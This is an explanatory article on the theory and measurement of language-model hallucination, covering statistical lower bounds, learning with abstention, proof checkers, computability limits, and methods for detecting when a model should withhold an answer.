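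The bound applies to arbitrary facts, where the correct answer to each question is random and independent of the others. With a probability of at least 99%, a model trained on N examples satisfies:

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and ln is the natural logarithm. The term 2/m corresponds to |V|/|E| in the first theorem, because each question has two valid responses, the correct answer and "I don't know". The term with N allows for the chance that the singleton rate is a poor estimate of what is missing.

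Suppose a model trains on 100 million examples, and 20 million of them each contain the only mention of one person's birthday. The singleton rate is 20%. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so the second term is 2/364, or 0.55 percentage points. The natural logarithm of 100 million is about 18.42, so the third term is 145.5/10,000, or 1.46 points. Subtracting both terms from the singleton rate gives a minimum error rate of 18.0%, less δ. Kalai and colleagues give the full proof in a supplement to the article.

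The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of data with the same singleton rate.

| Training examples | Singleton rate | Term for wrong answers | Term for sample size | Minimum error rate if δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20% | 0.55 points | 11.79 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 20% | 0.55 points | 1.46 points | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 20% | 0.55 points | 0.17 points | 19.3% |

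The article's main text gives a simpler version, in which a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training set. This is a good approximation only for very large training sets.

Kalai and colleagues also show that the bound is close to the best possible, by describing a calibrated model that makes few more errors than the bound requires. The model memorises every answer in the training data. For any other question, it outputs "I don't know" as often as the source does, and otherwise picks an answer at random. In the example with 100 million training examples, its error rate is at most about 20.1%.

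This model also shows why including abstentions in the training data isn't enough. When people write "I don't know", they are describing gaps in their own knowledge. A language model that copies how often they write it will still guess when it doesn't know an answer the writer would have known.

### The earlier bound and its assumptions

Kalai and Vempala proved the first bound of this kind in the 2023 paper. In their setting, the model generates statements without prompts and cannot abstain. They assume that each training document contains at most one fact, that all the facts are true, and that false statements greatly outnumber true ones. They also assume regularity. In its simplest form, this means that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true given the training data. Under these assumptions, if half of the posts about people's lunches report a lunch that no other post mentions,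 a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches it reports.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested how hallucination varies with the share of training facts that appear only once (the singleton rate). They used very simple models that choose each item in a sequence based on the one before it, and trained each model on 10,000 statements about films. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. This share can be below the singleton rate because the lower bound on hallucination subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

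Miao and Kearns then deliberately made models less calibrated by repeating some training examples. Repeating as few as 5% of them cut hallucination by up to 40%, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight configurations tested. The share of facts that appeared only once stayed the same, which supports the claim that hallucination depends on calibration as well as on missing facts.

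The regularity assumption is reasonable for birthdays but much less so for science, where some untested claims are far more plausible than others. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) replace it with a "frontier" of plausible candidates. If each candidate has a 50% chance of being true, a model that proposes them will average one discovery per hallucination. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and found that training data with more one-off facts led to more correct proposals that the models could not have seen in training. A model that never went beyond its training data would avoid the false proposals but also miss these discoveries.

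### Which models the bound applies to

The bound shows that a calibrated base model will generate false statements about arbitrary facts, even if its training data contain no errors and include abstentions. For other models, the inequality still holds but may allow an error rate of zero, because a large δ can offset the other terms.

Suppose the source gives a stranger's true birthday half of the time and "I don't know" the other half. A model that always outputs "I don't know" does so twice as often as the source, so δ is 0.5. The classifier built from this model rejects the true birthday, which comes up on a quarter of the trials, so its misclassification rate is 0.25. The theorem's minimum error rate is then 2 × 0.25 − 2/364 − 0.5, which is slightly below zero and therefore consistent with the model's actual error rate of zero.

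The preprint therefore has a passage headed "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models". In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues write that models with further training "should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". They mean that δ should be large, not that models should misjudge their own reliability. A model that abstains whenever it lacks the answer no longer matches the text it trained on, but it may still report its confidence accurately.

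OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 are consistent with this. On a multiple-choice test, the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy. The match was worse after reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards preferred outputs. Kalai and Vempala note that these measurements use a different kind of calibration from the one in their theorem, so they are only suggestive.

In his talk about the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala said that later training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. The theorem allows this but doesn't show how to do it, since developers would still have to get the model to abstain on the right questions. He and his co-authors argue that current tests discourage abstaining by giving no credit for it.

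The bound therefore supports the argument from omniscience less than it may seem to. Every finite training set leaves out some facts, and no training method can recover an arbitrary fact missing from the data. But a base model gives false answers because it fills those gaps with guesses, as often as the source would have given real answers.

### Errors that more facts would not prevent

Models also make errors on questions that contain all the information they need. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The correct answer is 1.

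Part of the problem is that language models process text in chunks, known as tokens, and this word might arrive as D, EEP, SEE and K. The model has to work out the letters inside each chunk before it can count them. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues conclude that R1 is a better model for this task, assuming the two had similar training data.

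The trigram model, an older design that predicts each word from only the two before it, shows the same kind of failure more clearly. Suppose it has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" or "his mind". Both openings end in "out of", so the model must give "her" the same probability in each. If both sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half of the time, however many sentences it has trained on.

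In other cases the obstacle is computing time. An encrypted message may fully determine the original text, but if the encryption is secure, no efficient program can recover it without the key. Kalai and colleagues use this example in their preprint to show that a calibrated model can err on a problem that is too hard to compute, even though "I don't know" would be a valid response.

Models can also get facts wrong even when those facts appeared many times in their training data. References to books and articles are the best-known example. Authors list their publications on their websites and CVs, and several indexes copy them, so few titles should appear only once. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references, yet language models have been notorious for it. They mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting legal research that contained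 invented cases.

They suggest that limited capacity may be one cause, because a model has to store titles along with everything else it has learned. A database built from the same training data would return the titles exactly, so letting a model consult one could reduce its errors even if the database contained nothing beyond that data.

### Whether past data can guarantee future answers

Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, argues that even a model with perfect recall of its training data would hallucinate. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli reached a similar conclusion by constructing a ground truth that contradicts every model, but he rejects their argument. He objects that real inputs and outputs have limited length, so their number is finite, and that "I don't know" should not simply count as a wrong answer.

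Xu's argument depends on the difference between a closed and an open world. In a closed world, future questions follow the same patterns as the training data, and enough data can make errors rare. Suzuki and colleagues' guarantee for Rote Memorizer relies on this condition. In an open world, a system may face an unlimited range of situations and tasks, and past patterns may not hold. Xu uses Bertrand Russell's example of a turkey that is fed at the same time every day and concludes that it always will be, until the day the farmer slaughters it.

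Xu divides hallucinations into two types. Type I is false memorisation, in which a model contradicts its training data, for example by getting the title of a well-known book wrong. Developers can in principle correct all such errors, because the training data are finite. Type II is false generalisation, in which a model extends a pattern to a new case where it doesn't hold. Xu considers this type inevitable, because several generalisations can fit the same data and the data don't guarantee which one will hold in future.

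Xu doesn't count outdated knowledge as hallucination. His example is someone who learned that the capital of China is Chang'an, which was once true. But if hallucination means giving a false answer as if it were true, a model that names Chang'an today does hallucinate. This definition makes the open-world problem larger than Xu's types suggest.

Xu rejects abstention as a solution because people don't want a machine that can only repeat what it has memorised. In his example, a system told that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x should be able to answer "What is 1 × 2?" This is a fair objection to a system that only looks up stored answers. But the answer follows logically from the two statements, so a system that draws only valid conclusions from true premises could give it without risk. Such a system would answer many new questions and abstain where it could only extend a pattern. Xu accepts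 that a model can avoid many supposedly inevitable errors by answering "I don't know".

A model can also limit its claims to the period its information covers. If Australia later moves its capital, "The capital of Australia is Canberra" will become false, but "In October 2026, the capital of Australia was Canberra" will still be true. The same works for patterns, since "The farmer has brought food every morning so far" is true even on the turkey's last morning. This requires a record that was correct and information about when it was correct, but no knowledge of the future.

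The limited claim may not answer the question, though. Someone who asks what the capital is usually wants to know what it is now, and an answer for an earlier date leaves them to judge whether it has changed. Similarly, the turkey would want to know about tomorrow, which it cannot determine from an accurate record of past breakfasts.

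## How a system with limited knowledge can avoid wrong answers

A system that outputs only what follows from correct information never gives a wrong answer, however little information it has. The trivial cases are a system that always abstains and a correct lookup table, such as the ten-capitals program. A more useful system would also answer some questions whose answers it was not given, and abstain whenever it could be wrong.

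### Answering where every possible rule agrees

Suppose an exam has marks from 0 to 100, fractions included, and a single pass mark that the system doesn't know. The system has two examples, in which the answer to "Did a student with 30 pass?" is No and the answer to "Did a student with 70 pass?" is Yes. The pass mark must therefore be above 30 and no higher than 70.

If a system's only information about an exam is that the pass mark lies between 30 and 70, it can still say that a mark of 20 fails and a mark of 85 passes. A mark of 50 would pass if the pass mark were 40 but fail if it were 60, so the system abstains, as it does for every mark between 30 and 70. If the questions are spread evenly over marks from 0 to 100, the system answers 60% of them correctly and abstains on the rest, without having the exact pass mark.

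The same method works for other kinds of rule. The system starts with a list of hypotheses, which are all the rules that might be correct, and removes any that contradict an example. It answers a question only if all the remaining hypotheses give the same answer. The correct rule never contradicts a correct example, so it stays on the list, and any answer that all the remaining hypotheses give must be correct.

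More examples make the gap smaller. If the system can choose its next example, it can ask about 50, and either answer cuts the gap from 40 marks to 20. After six examples chosen this way, the gap is 0.625 marks and the system can answer more than 99% of questions. Random examples shrink the gap more slowly. After 99 of them, the gap is at most 2 marks on average, and after 999 it is at most 0.2.

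Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, used this method to strengthen the standard definition of learning from examples. Leslie Valiant published that definition in 1984. It requires a learner to find, with high probability, a rule that is right in most new cases. Rivest and Sloan wanted a learner that produces a program that can answer "Yes", "No" or "I don't know". They call the learner reliable if every Yes and No the program gives is correct.

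A program that always abstains is reliable in this sense, so the program must also be useful. For any tolerances ε and δ that the user chooses, it must, with probability at least 1 − δ, abstain on at most a fraction ε of cases. An unlucky set of examples can therefore make the program abstain too often, but can't make it give a wrong answer.

Their main example is a simplified version of the American tax rule for who counts as a dependent, which combines facts such as age, income and family relationship. Finding an arbitrary rule of this kind from examples alone probably takes too much computing time, so a teacher breaks it into parts. One lesson covers "is my child or my parent", and another "is under 19 or in college". In each lesson the learner keeps every simple formula that fits the examples. In later lessons it uses an example only if all the formulas it has kept for each earlier part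 agree on it. The finished program might abstain on a taxpayer's great-great-great-granddaughter, because that case is so rare that the examples never settled it.

Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener studied the same idea in 2010 under the name "perfect selective classification", in which a classifier makes no errors on the cases it accepts.

### How many abstentions it takes

In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) require a system to avoid wrong answers while keeping its total number of abstentions within a fixed limit. Each time the system abstains, it receives the correct answer. It must meet both requirements whatever order the questions come in, even if an opponent chooses the order to cause trouble.

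A system can memorise answers. It abstains the first time each question comes up, stores the correct answer and repeats it from then on, so it may abstain once for every possible question. It can instead keep a set of hypotheses and answer only when all the remaining ones agree. Whenever it abstains, at least two hypotheses disagree, so learning the correct answer rules out at least one. A system that starts with 40 hypotheses therefore abstains at most 39 times.

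Li and colleagues compare the two methods with an example about a bar. One regular starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. The system has to predict whether a group will fight, without being told who these two people are. With 20 regulars there are 1,048,576 possible groups, and a system that memorises outcomes could abstain that many times. But there are only 20 × 19 = 380 ways to choose the two people, so a system that compares hypotheses abstains at most 379 times. It can then answer correctly about every group, including the million or so it was never shown.

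A system can sometimes work out a new answer before it has found the whole rule. In another of their examples, the cost of a route section is the sum of the costs of its features. If a section with features a, b and c costs 3, and a section with only a costs 1, then a section with b and c must cost 2. The system can give that answer with certainty, but it has to abstain on a section with only c, because c could account for any part of the 2.

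For some rules, a system can avoid every error only by declining to answer an extremely large number of times. Suppose a panel has 40 switches, and a light comes on exactly when certain switches are all on. A system that predicts "off" whenever it is unsure will make at most 41 mistakes, because each time the light comes on unexpectedly, the system learns that none of the switches that were off is needed.

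A system that must never be wrong may have to abstain more than a million times on the same panel. An opponent could divide the switches into 20 pairs and always turn on exactly one switch in each pair, which allows 2^20, or 1,048,576, settings. Even if the light has stayed off every time so far, the system can't tell whether a new setting will turn it on, because the 20 switches that are now on might be exactly the ones the light needs. The system therefore has to abstain on every setting. According to Li and colleagues, with n switches the number of abstentions can grow in proportion to 2^(n/2), while a guessing system makes at most n + 1 mistakes.

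### When the assumptions are false

The guarantee that a system never errs holds only if the correct rule is on the initial list and the examples have correct labels. If either condition fails, all the remaining rules can give the same wrong answer.

Suppose the real pass mark was 85, and the student with 70 was recorded as passing because of a clerical error. The system will answer Yes for every mark from 70 to 85, so it will be wrong on 15% of all questions and a quarter of those it answers. In Li and colleagues' setting it would never correct the mistake, because it receives correct answers only after abstaining, and it never abstains on marks above 70.

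Li and colleagues also give an example of what happens when the list of hypotheses is too short. An unknown rule turns 2 into 2 and 8 into 4, and the system is asked what it does to 1. If the system assumes the rule is a straight line, the only line that fits gives 5/3. If it assumes the rule measures the distance from some unknown point, the point must be 4 and the answer is 3. Neither system would abstain, and the correct answer in the example is 3. A system that allowed for both kinds of rule would abstain, receive the answer 3 and discard the straight lines.

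A longer list of hypotheses is more likely to include the correct one, but its hypotheses also disagree more often, so the system abstains more. For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, the list has to include every possible assignment of dates to people. The hypotheses then disagree about everyone whose birthday isn't in the examples, no matter how many other birthdays the examples include. The system can only repeat the birthdays it has stored, as a lookup table does.

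The guarantee is also weaker when the system's observations depend on chance. Li and colleagues consider a system that estimates a biased coin's probability of heads from observed tosses. By their formula, 1,060 tosses are enough for a 99% chance that the estimate is within 5 percentage points of the true value. More tosses raise that chance, but never to 100%, because a coin that can land either way can produce any sequence of heads and tails.

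So the designer of a sound system doesn't need to know every answer, but does need some true general information, such as the fact that the exam has a single pass mark. The two students' results can't establish that fact. If examiners had also failed everyone above 90 on suspicion of cheating, neither result would have changed, but the system would have been wrong about a mark of 95.

### Proof checkers

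In mathematics, a system can be sound without learning a rule from examples. A proof checker is a program that takes a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps.

A designer can turn a proof checker into a question-answering system by connecting it to a program that proposes proofs, such as a language model. Given a statement, the system answers Yes if the checker accepts a proof of it, and No if the checker accepts a proof that it is false. If neither happens within an hour, the system outputs "I don't know".

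For example, suppose someone asks whether 8,051 is a prime number. The language model suggests that it equals 79 × 101. The checker multiplies the two numbers, gets 7,979 and rejects the suggestion. The model then suggests 83 × 97, which does equal 8,051, so the system answers No. The checker didn't need a list of primes, and the model's mistake only delayed the answer. Even if nearly all of the model's suggestions were wrong, the system would still be sound.

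This soundness holds only if the axioms are true, the checker works correctly, and the formal statement means the same as the user's question. If the language model also translates the question from English and makes a mistake, the checker may accept a valid proof of a different statement.

The system is also incomplete, meaning it can't settle every statement. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that reasonable axioms for arithmetic always leave some statements neither proved nor refuted, and Barkley Rosser later extended the result to any consistent axioms of this kind that a program can list. The system has to abstain on those statements. It also abstains when a proof exists but the language model doesn't find it within the hour.

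Without a time limit, a program could go through every possible proof in order of length, and it would eventually find a proof or a refutation if one existed. If neither existed, it would run forever, and the user would never learn that no answer was coming.

### Why explicit abstention limits coverage

An ideal program would answer every statement that the axioms prove or refute and output "I don't know" for the rest. Imamura uses inseparability, an idea from computability theory, to show that no such program exists.

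Let A and B be two sets with no members in common. A set S separates them if it contains everything in A and nothing in B. Items in neither A nor B can be inside S or outside it. A and B are computably inseparable if no set that separates them has a program that always finishes and correctly reports whether a given item is in that set.

Imamura's lemma connects this to abstention. Suppose a program F always finishes and returns Yes, No or "I don't know", and that it returns Yes for everything in A and No for everything in B. Let S be the set of items for which F returns Yes. S contains all of A and nothing from B, so it separates them, and running F shows whether an item is in S. If A and B are computably inseparable, F therefore can't exist.

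Allowing F to abstain does not affect this argument, because S depends only on where F returns Yes. Inputs for which F returns "I don't know" fall outside S, as do those for which it returns No.

The remaining step is to find an inseparable pair. Let A be the set of programs that stop and print "yes" when their input is their own text, and let B be the set that stop and print "no" on that input. Suppose F covers both sets correctly. A programmer can then write a program D that takes the text of any program P and runs F on it. D prints "no" if F returns Yes and "yes" if F returns anything else.

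When D runs on its own text, it prints "no" if F answers Yes and "yes" if F answers No, so F is wrong either way. F can avoid an error only by abstaining. But then D prints "yes", so D belongs to A and F has failed to answer a question it was supposed to cover.

As with the halting problem, a table of special cases can't repair F, because each new version of F has its own D. A sound program must therefore leave out infinitely many members of A and B.

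The same limit applies to arithmetic. Now let A be the statements that some consistent set of axioms proves, and B the statements that it refutes. For each program P, the claim that P prints "yes" when given its own text as input can be written as an arithmetical statement. A record of the run can serve as a proof of that statement if P prints "yes", or as a refutation if P prints "no". So a program that correctly answered every provable or refutable statement would also separate the two sets of programs, which is impossible. Imamura credits the inseparability of provable and refutable statements to a 1958 paper by Raymond Smullyan.

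Gödel showed that some statements have no proof or refutation. Imamura's result goes further, because it means that any sound program that always responds must abstain even on some statements that do have a proof or refutation.

With a halting oracle, the system could determine whether the search for a proof or refutation would ever stop, and abstain if it would not. The system needs the oracle only for complete coverage, since a proof checker with a one-hour limit is sound without one.

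Imamura doesn't claim a new theorem of computability theory, and says the result covers only the worst case. The result doesn't estimate how often a real system would have to abstain. The statement about D is highly artificial, and infinitely many abstentions, like infinitely many errors, can be too rare to matter in practice.

The limit also does not apply to theories where a program can decide every statement. Besides Presburger arithmetic, Imamura gives the example of real closed fields, a theory of the real numbers with addition, multiplication and comparison. Alfred Tarski found a procedure that decides every statement in this theory, such as "every positive number has a square root".

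### Avoiding falsehood and keeping variety

Language models also write stories, summaries and lists, tasks that have many acceptable outputs. A program that always writes "Canberra is the capital of Australia" never writes anything false, but is useless for most writing. For these tasks, coverage means breadth, the range of valid text a program can produce.

Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan studied a program that receives a growing list of valid texts and has to produce new ones. The list contains no examples of invalid text, which makes it hard to avoid errors while still producing a wide range of valid texts.

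Suppose a program produces numbers instead of texts, and every even number is valid. The odd numbers are either all valid or valid only up to some limit, and the program has no information about which. It can avoid errors forever by producing only even numbers, but if all the odd numbers are valid, it leaves out half of the valid numbers.

Suppose the examples so far include 1, 3 and 5. If 5 is the limit, then 7 is an error. If there is no limit, a program that never goes beyond the odd numbers in its examples leaves out valid numbers. More examples don't settle which is true. If 7 appears, the same problem arises with 9, because any finite list of valid numbers is compatible both with some limit and with none.

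Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues proved a general trade-off between avoiding hallucination and preserving variety in a model's output. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) summarise the result as showing that a model can reduce its hallucination rate below a critical threshold only through a drastic loss of variety, known as mode collapse.

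In the example with numbers, a judge who could recognise invalid numbers would remove the difficulty. The program could submit 7 to the judge before showing it to anyone else, and a rejection would reveal the limit. The judge would only have to be right about the numbers submitted.

The trade-off also matters less for factual questions. Someone who asks for the capital of Australia needs one correct answer, and a system that always words it the same way loses nothing important. The trade-off matters more for someone who wants a list of possible causes of an illness, because a system that lists only the most certain ones may omit the right one.

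### Karpowicz's four properties

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, argues that four desirable properties can't always hold together. He models a language model as an "auction of ideas", in which its internal components hold separate pieces of knowledge and compete to influence the answer. Each component submits a report, and an account records a payment to or from each one. The four properties are:

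- **Truthfulness:** no component can gain by misreporting its knowledge, whatever the others report.
- **Conservation:** the payments add up to zero.
- **Participation:** no component with relevant knowledge loses by taking part.
- **Optimality:** the answer is the best one that the available knowledge allows.

His main theorem is that no mechanism can have all four when the components contest a relevant fact, which roughly means that they all hold it. The proof comes from the economics of auctions. Under the theorem's conditions, truthfulness and optimality together fix the formula for each payment, except for one adjustable term that can depend only on the other components' reports. For the payments to sum to zero, these adjustable terms must sum to a total that the formula determines.

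Suppose two components hold the same fact, and the required total is 1 if at least one of them reveals it and 0 if neither does. Let a be the term that depends on the second component's report, and b the term that depends on the first's. Each term's subscript is 1 if the component it depends on reveals the fact and 0 if it doesn't.

| Who reveals the fact | Sum of the terms | Total if they hold the same fact | Total if they hold different facts |
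|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | a₀ + b₀ | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first | a₀ + b₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Only the second | a₁ + b₀ | 1 | 1 |
| Both | a₁ + b₁ | 1 | 2 |

The top and bottom rows together contain all four terms, as do the two middle rows, so the two pairs must have the same total. When the components hold the same fact, the top and bottom rows add up to 1 and the middle rows add up to 2, so no values of the terms can fit all four rows. When they hold different facts, both pairs add up to 2, and all four rows fit if a₀ and b₀ are 0 and a₁ and b₁ are 1.

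This calculation doesn't depend on whether the model's answer is false. Karpowicz says that his theorem doesn't prove that the output is incorrect, and that an unbalanced account can accompany a correct answer. He also notes that the proof never uses participation, so the conflict is among the other three properties. The conflict disappears if honesty has to be beneficial only on average, or if one available response expresses the whole relevant truth, as "Canberra" would for a question about Australia's capital.

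Karpowicz extends the argument to how a transformer, the usual design for a language model, combines its components' outputs into probabilities. In a small example, the model correctly continues "The quick brown" with "fox", but the account is still out of balance by 5.563. The imbalance is positive for every model of this form. Merging two components on paper changes the figure without changing the model's output. Karpowicz therefore describes the figure as bookkeeping, not as evidence that an answer is false or unsupported.

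Karpowicz's measure of hallucination adds up the false content in a response and the true content that the response leaves out, so "I don't know" is penalized even though it contains no falsehood. He illustrates the trade-offs with a question about the outcome of trade talks, put to a model that knows about the talks but not how they ended. The model could reply that the countries were negotiating a trade agreement but that it doesn't know the outcome. Karpowicz says this reply is truthful and uses the available knowledge, but he objects that users may find it less satisfying than an invented agreement.

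The impossibility claim therefore depends heavily on his definitions. If a model hallucinates whenever it lacks any of the four properties, some models can't avoid hallucinating on some questions. But if hallucination means a false answer presented as true, the theorem doesn't rule out a model that never hallucinates, because a model can lack one of the properties and still say nothing false.

Another of Karpowicz's theorems, which bears more directly on omniscience, concerns a checker that tests whether a response follows from a supplied body of evidence. The checker can do this without having the correct answer to the user's question, provided that the response makes a finite number of claims and a program can decide whether the evidence entails each one. To handle every possible claim, the checker must in effect have access to everything the evidence entails, but this may be a tiny part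 of everything that is true.

If all the evidence is true, everything it entails is true, so a system that outputs only answers the checker approves gives no false answers. But if the evidence contains an error, the checker can approve a false answer. In Karpowicz's example, a document states that water boils at 100°C at every altitude. The checker would approve that figure for the summit of Everest, where water boils at about 70°C.

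## How a model can tell which answers to withhold

The ten-capitals program abstains at the right moments because a failed lookup is easy to detect. A language model has no table in which to look up facts. Training adjusts billions of numbers together, and nobody has a list of the facts they contain, so nothing marks where the model's knowledge ends. The strongest remaining form of the argument from omniscience is that a model seems to need perfect knowledge of itself to abstain whenever it would be wrong, and such self-knowledge may be as unattainable as knowing everything.

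To never hallucinate, a model needs a test that never approves a wrong answer, but the test may reject any number of correct ones. Suppose a model has learned 150 capitals correctly and 45 incorrectly, and its test approves only 60 of the correct ones. The model then withholds 90 correct answers but never gives a wrong capital.

Accurate self-knowledge would not be enough either. A model that learned from a misprint that Sydney is Australia's capital could correctly report that it has a firm answer, and the answer would still be false. The model needs a signal that correlates with being right, not just with having an answer.

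Knowing more can make it harder for a model to tell which answers to withhold. OpenAI's post on hallucination gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can simply answer "I don't know", while a model that knows some has to work out how far to trust its answer.

### Calibration and discrimination

Most methods give each answer a confidence score and withhold those below a threshold. The right threshold depends on how bad a wrong answer would be, but no threshold helps if the scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones.

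Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 75 right and reports 75% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, since its confidence matches how often it is right. But because every answer has the same confidence, a confidence threshold would either keep all 100 answers or withhold all of them. Withholding 20 answers at random would remove about 15 right ones and 5 wrong ones.

Another model also gets 75 right, but it reports 95% confidence on 60 questions and 45% on the other 40. It is right on 57 of the 60 and 18 of the 40, so it is perfectly calibrated too. If it withholds the 40 low-confidence answers, it gives 57 right answers and 3 wrong ones, but it also withholds 18 right answers. The two models differ in discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

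A model can also discriminate well without being calibrated. If it reports 51% confidence for every right answer and 50% for every wrong one, it is badly calibrated, but a threshold between the two values perfectly separates the right answers from the wrong ones.

Researchers usually measure discrimination by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. It is 0.5 for the model that always reports 75%, 0.82 for the model with two levels of confidence, and 1 for the model that reports 51% and 50%.

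In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that large models were fairly well calibrated, meaning they could estimate fairly well how often their own answers were right. Yona and colleagues accept this result, but argue that eliminating errors requires discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and that models are still much weaker at this.

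### The probability of an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. A model might give "Canberra" a probability of 95% when asked for Australia's capital, but give every date less than 0.3% when asked for a stranger's birthday, which it can only guess.

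This signal requires no extra computation, but it depends on wording. The model may divide the 95% between "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", which makes each reply look doubtful. The signal also measures how well the words fit the training text, so a common misconception can score higher than a little-known fact.

The same scores show how strongly a model leans towards abstaining. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked at the scores just before a model produces its first token. They subtracted the highest score of any token that begins an abstention from the highest score of any token that begins an ordinary answer. A positive difference, or margin, means the model leans towards answering. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The questions included some with no definite answer,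 some about a passage that didn't contain the answer, and some that needed several documents, one of which was missing.

The margin predicted whether a model would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases. Its AUROC for separating answerable from unanswerable questions averaged 0.811 and ranged from 0.640 to 0.913. But the margin was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

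These figures don't measure how well the margin separates right answers from wrong ones. A question about a stranger's birthday is answerable, but a model can lean firmly towards answering it and still give the wrong date.

### Stated confidence

A user can also ask a model how sure it is, or judge this from its wording. The model generates "I'm 90% sure" in the same way as any other text, so the figure may be only weakly related to the probabilities it used to generate the answer.

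Yona and colleagues measure the mismatch by comparing how confident a reader would take the model to be with how often the model contradicts itself when asked again. Suppose it states a birthday flatly, so a reader would take it to be 95% confident, but 70% of its repeated answers give other dates. Its internal confidence is then 30%, and the gap is 65 points. The answer's score is 1 minus the gap, or 0.35.

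Yona and colleagues average such scores evenly across levels of internal confidence, so that a model can't do well just by being sure of most things. A score of 0.5 means that the model's wording is unrelated to its internal confidence, and 1 means that they match. Leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. They also cite findings that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, express their confidence better than other models even though they often hallucinate more.

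A simpler approach is to tell the model to abstain when it lacks evidence, which leaves the judgement to the model. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, gave three older OpenAI models this instruction and 100 questions with no source text. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained on all 100, but GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on only 62. The test counted every answer as a hallucination, even a true one, so it measured how well the models followed the instruction, not whether they could identify their own errors.

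### Agreement among repeated answers

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates when Kalai and colleagues asked it three times for the same birthday. Such disagreement is a sign that a model is guessing, since a guessing model will often give a different answer the next time.

Comparing the replies word for word would count "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" as a disagreement. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, compares meanings instead:

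1. The system asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks its words.
2. Another program groups the replies that mean the same thing.
3. The system works out the probability p of each group, for instance as its share of the replies, and calculates −Σ p ln p, the sum running over the groups.

If ten replies all mean Canberra, there is one group and the entropy is zero. If eight replies give the year 1912 and two give 1913, the entropy is 0.50. If ten replies give ten different birthdays, it is 2.30, the highest value possible with ten replies. The system withholds the answer if the entropy is too high.

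Yona and colleagues collected published measurements of how well such signals separate right answers from wrong ones. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks. The best result for GPT-4 on medical questions was also 0.79, and GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies, where many of the facts are obscure. For realistic factual questions, most results fell between 0.70 and 0.85.

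Checking whether a model's replies agree can't catch a mistake the model makes every time. Hintsanen built a gate that averages three scores: agreement among three replies, stability when the question is reworded, and the share of the reply's main words that appear in the supplied text. The gate subtracts this average from 1 and blocks the reply if the result exceeds 0.55. In a test of ten questions, each with two contradictory sources, the model should have abstained every time, but the gate let through seven answers from GPT-4o and seven from GPT-4o-mini. The models had picked one source and repeated it consistently. Even the lowest scores reported for these cases, 0.67, 0.46 and 0.26, give 0.54, just under the limit.

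Both models abstained on all ten of these questions when instructed to do so. But they also abstained on one of ten questions that the supplied text did answer, a mistake the gate did not make. These results show how the methods can fail, but ten questions of each type are too few to estimate how often they would.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Researchers can also look for signals inside the model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers identified features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced how some strengthen or suppress others. Features are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts.

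"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default. A group of "can't answer" features is active from the start and pushes the model towards replying that it lacks information. When a question mentions something familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features become active and suppress this default, so the model answers. The invented name "Michael Batkin" does not activate those features strongly enough to suppress the default, so the model declines to name his sport.

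The researchers then activated the "known answer" features directly during the question about Batkin, and the model fairly consistently answered that he plays chess. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the features affect whether the model abstains.

The same mechanism can fail without any interference. If the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person, the "known entity" features may still suppress the default, and the model then invents a plausible answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. The features respond to whether a name is familiar, which only roughly indicates whether the model has the fact the user wants.

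Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that people need hours to interpret each result. The study explains particular replies and gives no error rate.

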